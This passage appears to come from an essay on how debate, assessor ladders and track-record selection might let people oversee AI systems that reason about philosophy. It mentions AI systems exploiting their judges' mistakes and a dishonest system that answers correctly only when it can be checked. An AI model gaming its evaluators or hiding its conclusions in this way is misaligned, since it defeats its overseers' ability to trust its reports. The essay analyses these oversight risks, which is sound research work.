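A judge's error rate depends on the questions asked. People may be right about nearly all the questions they normally meet but wrong about most of the strange ones that trained debaters put to them. Irving warns that debaters could concentrate on questions that very rarely come up in ordinary life, so a low everyday error rate doesn't make a debate safe.

If developers measure ε on ordinary questions, Bob may be able to overrule every answer about a strange subject, because it comes up so rarely. Alice then can't win a debate that depends on that subject. If they measure ε on the questions that arise in debates, Bob has less freedom, but the developers have to assume that people are nearly always right about those questions too, which is much of what is in doubt when the debate is about free will or population ethics.

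Bob's set of questions would also be too long to write down, so Irving borrows a device from cross-examination and asks a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, about each question as it comes up. Sampling questions at random shows whether Cliff overrules too many. But Cliff would have to plan for a great many possible questions in advance, and Irving isn't sure how to avoid this.

### Dai's objections to the scheme

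Dai asked how anyone could choose ε when many of the questions that matter have no known answers.

Irving suggested two approaches. Researchers can sometimes use more resources to get more accurate answers, for example by giving a team of experts more time, and compare these with judges' usual answers. Alternatively, developers could set ε according to what they need the system to do. They would raise it, giving Bob more power, until the system stopped making useful progress, and then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this was not ideal.

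The comparison with experts can reveal mistakes that come from haste or ignorance, but not mistakes that the experts share, and philosophers still disagree about free will after decades of studying it. The other approach measures how cautious a system can be while remaining useful, which may be less cautious than it needs to be. If a system becomes useless at an ε of 2 per cent, developers would run it at slightly less than that, even if people were wrong 10 per cent of the time.

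Dai's other objection was that Bob might be able to overrule every answer that matters. Dai imagined replacing the human judge with an oracle that can determine whether any computer program will eventually stop. Alice wants to show that a particular program stops, and she can't prove it without the oracle. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all the answers the oracle could give, so Bob can overrule all of them and Alice loses, even though the oracle never makes a mistake.

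In that exchange, Irving discussed how to set ε but did not answer this objection, which is a serious one for philosophy. Very few of the questions people answer in their lives bear on whether determinism rules out blame, so even a small ε could let Bob discard all of them. Developers could reduce the problem by setting a separate limit for each subject, but they would then need to know how reliable people are on that subject, so they would again face the question of how to set ε.

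### A ladder of AI philosophers

If human judges are the weak point, developers could try to replace them gradually with better ones. Bentham's Bulldog proposes that human philosophers assess how well AI systems do philosophy, and that developers use the assessments to improve the systems. The improved systems would then assess the next generation, and so on. At each stage, the assessors would grade the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agree with the conclusion.

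The ladder relies on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce. This is plausible up to a point, since many people who could never have written Derek Parfit's books can see that they are excellent. If assessors can recognise work slightly better than their own, each generation can surpass the last. Bentham's Bulldog isn't certain this will work, but gives about a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

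However, readers can recognise Parfit's skill without accepting his conclusions. Van Inwagen had no doubt about Lewis's ability but still thought Lewis was wrong about free will. Assessors who mark only skill could produce systems that defend both sides ever more skilfully. If they also count some conclusions as signs of bad reasoning, they have to decide which ones. One philosopher would mark a system down for preferring Z to A, while another would praise it for following the argument.

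Parfit is also a misleading example because he did not learn to write by training on an assessor's scores. On the ladder, each generation trains on the previous generation's assessments and can learn to exploit the mistakes in them. Checking a solution to a maths problem is usually easier than finding one, yet Wang's judges accepted more and more wrong solutions once a model trained against them. Good philosophy might be easy to recognise only while nobody is training systems to imitate it.

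Kenton and colleagues' experiment resembles one rung of such a ladder, since a weaker model assessed a stronger one. Debate helped the judge stay reliable, which is encouraging, but the debates were about mathematics and had strict word limits. Engels and colleagues (2025) studied longer chains, in which a trusted system oversees a stronger one that then becomes the next overseer. Elasky and colleagues report that, at a given gap in ability, debate did best of the four kinds of oversight they compared, but every kind worked less well as the overseen system grew stronger.

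Smaller steps between generations would make each assessment more reliable but would require more assessments. If each generation has a 95 per cent chance of assessing the next one well enough, and a single failure ruins every later assessment, a series of ten succeeds about 60 per cent of the time.

Bentham's Bulldog suggests running several ladders with different AI systems and trusting them where they converge. This would catch mistakes that affect only one ladder. But the systems would probably learn from much of the same human writing and start from similar human assessors, so they could converge on a shared mistake.

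### Choosing ways of reasoning by their record

The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed another plan, which Bentham's Bulldog describes as arguably the most promising. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways. One might give more weight to intuitions and another to simplicity, or one might trust judgments about particular cases and another general principles. The developers would test the systems on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting. They would then ask the systems with the best records philosophical questions and trust their answers.

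One advantage of the plan over the ladder and debate is that no human verdict on a philosophical question affects which system wins, so the systems have no reason to learn which philosophical arguments persuade people. Their reputation depends only on questions where observation or a proof can show they are wrong.

Its key assumption is that the best ways of reasoning about checkable questions are also the best for philosophy. This is likely true of some habits. A system that notices ambiguous words, doesn't neglect scale and updates correctly on evidence should do better on almost any question.

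But a record can select between two ways of reasoning only if they answer some of the test questions differently. Suppose two systems reason identically about mathematics, science and the future, but when a moral principle conflicts with a strong intuition about a case, one gives up the principle and the other the intuition. They would get the same scores and might still disagree about both Z and Dana. This is the earlier worry about wrong starting points, which Bentham's Bulldog also raises against Shulman's plan.

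People already face a version of this problem. In the eight-week project on AI risk, the superforecasters' outstanding records did not persuade the concerned participants, who evidently didn't think that success on one kind of question settled whom to believe about another.

Developers would also have to trust that a system reports its philosophical conclusions honestly. Its record could only establish that it answers correctly when people can check, and a dishonest system that could identify those questions would have the same record.
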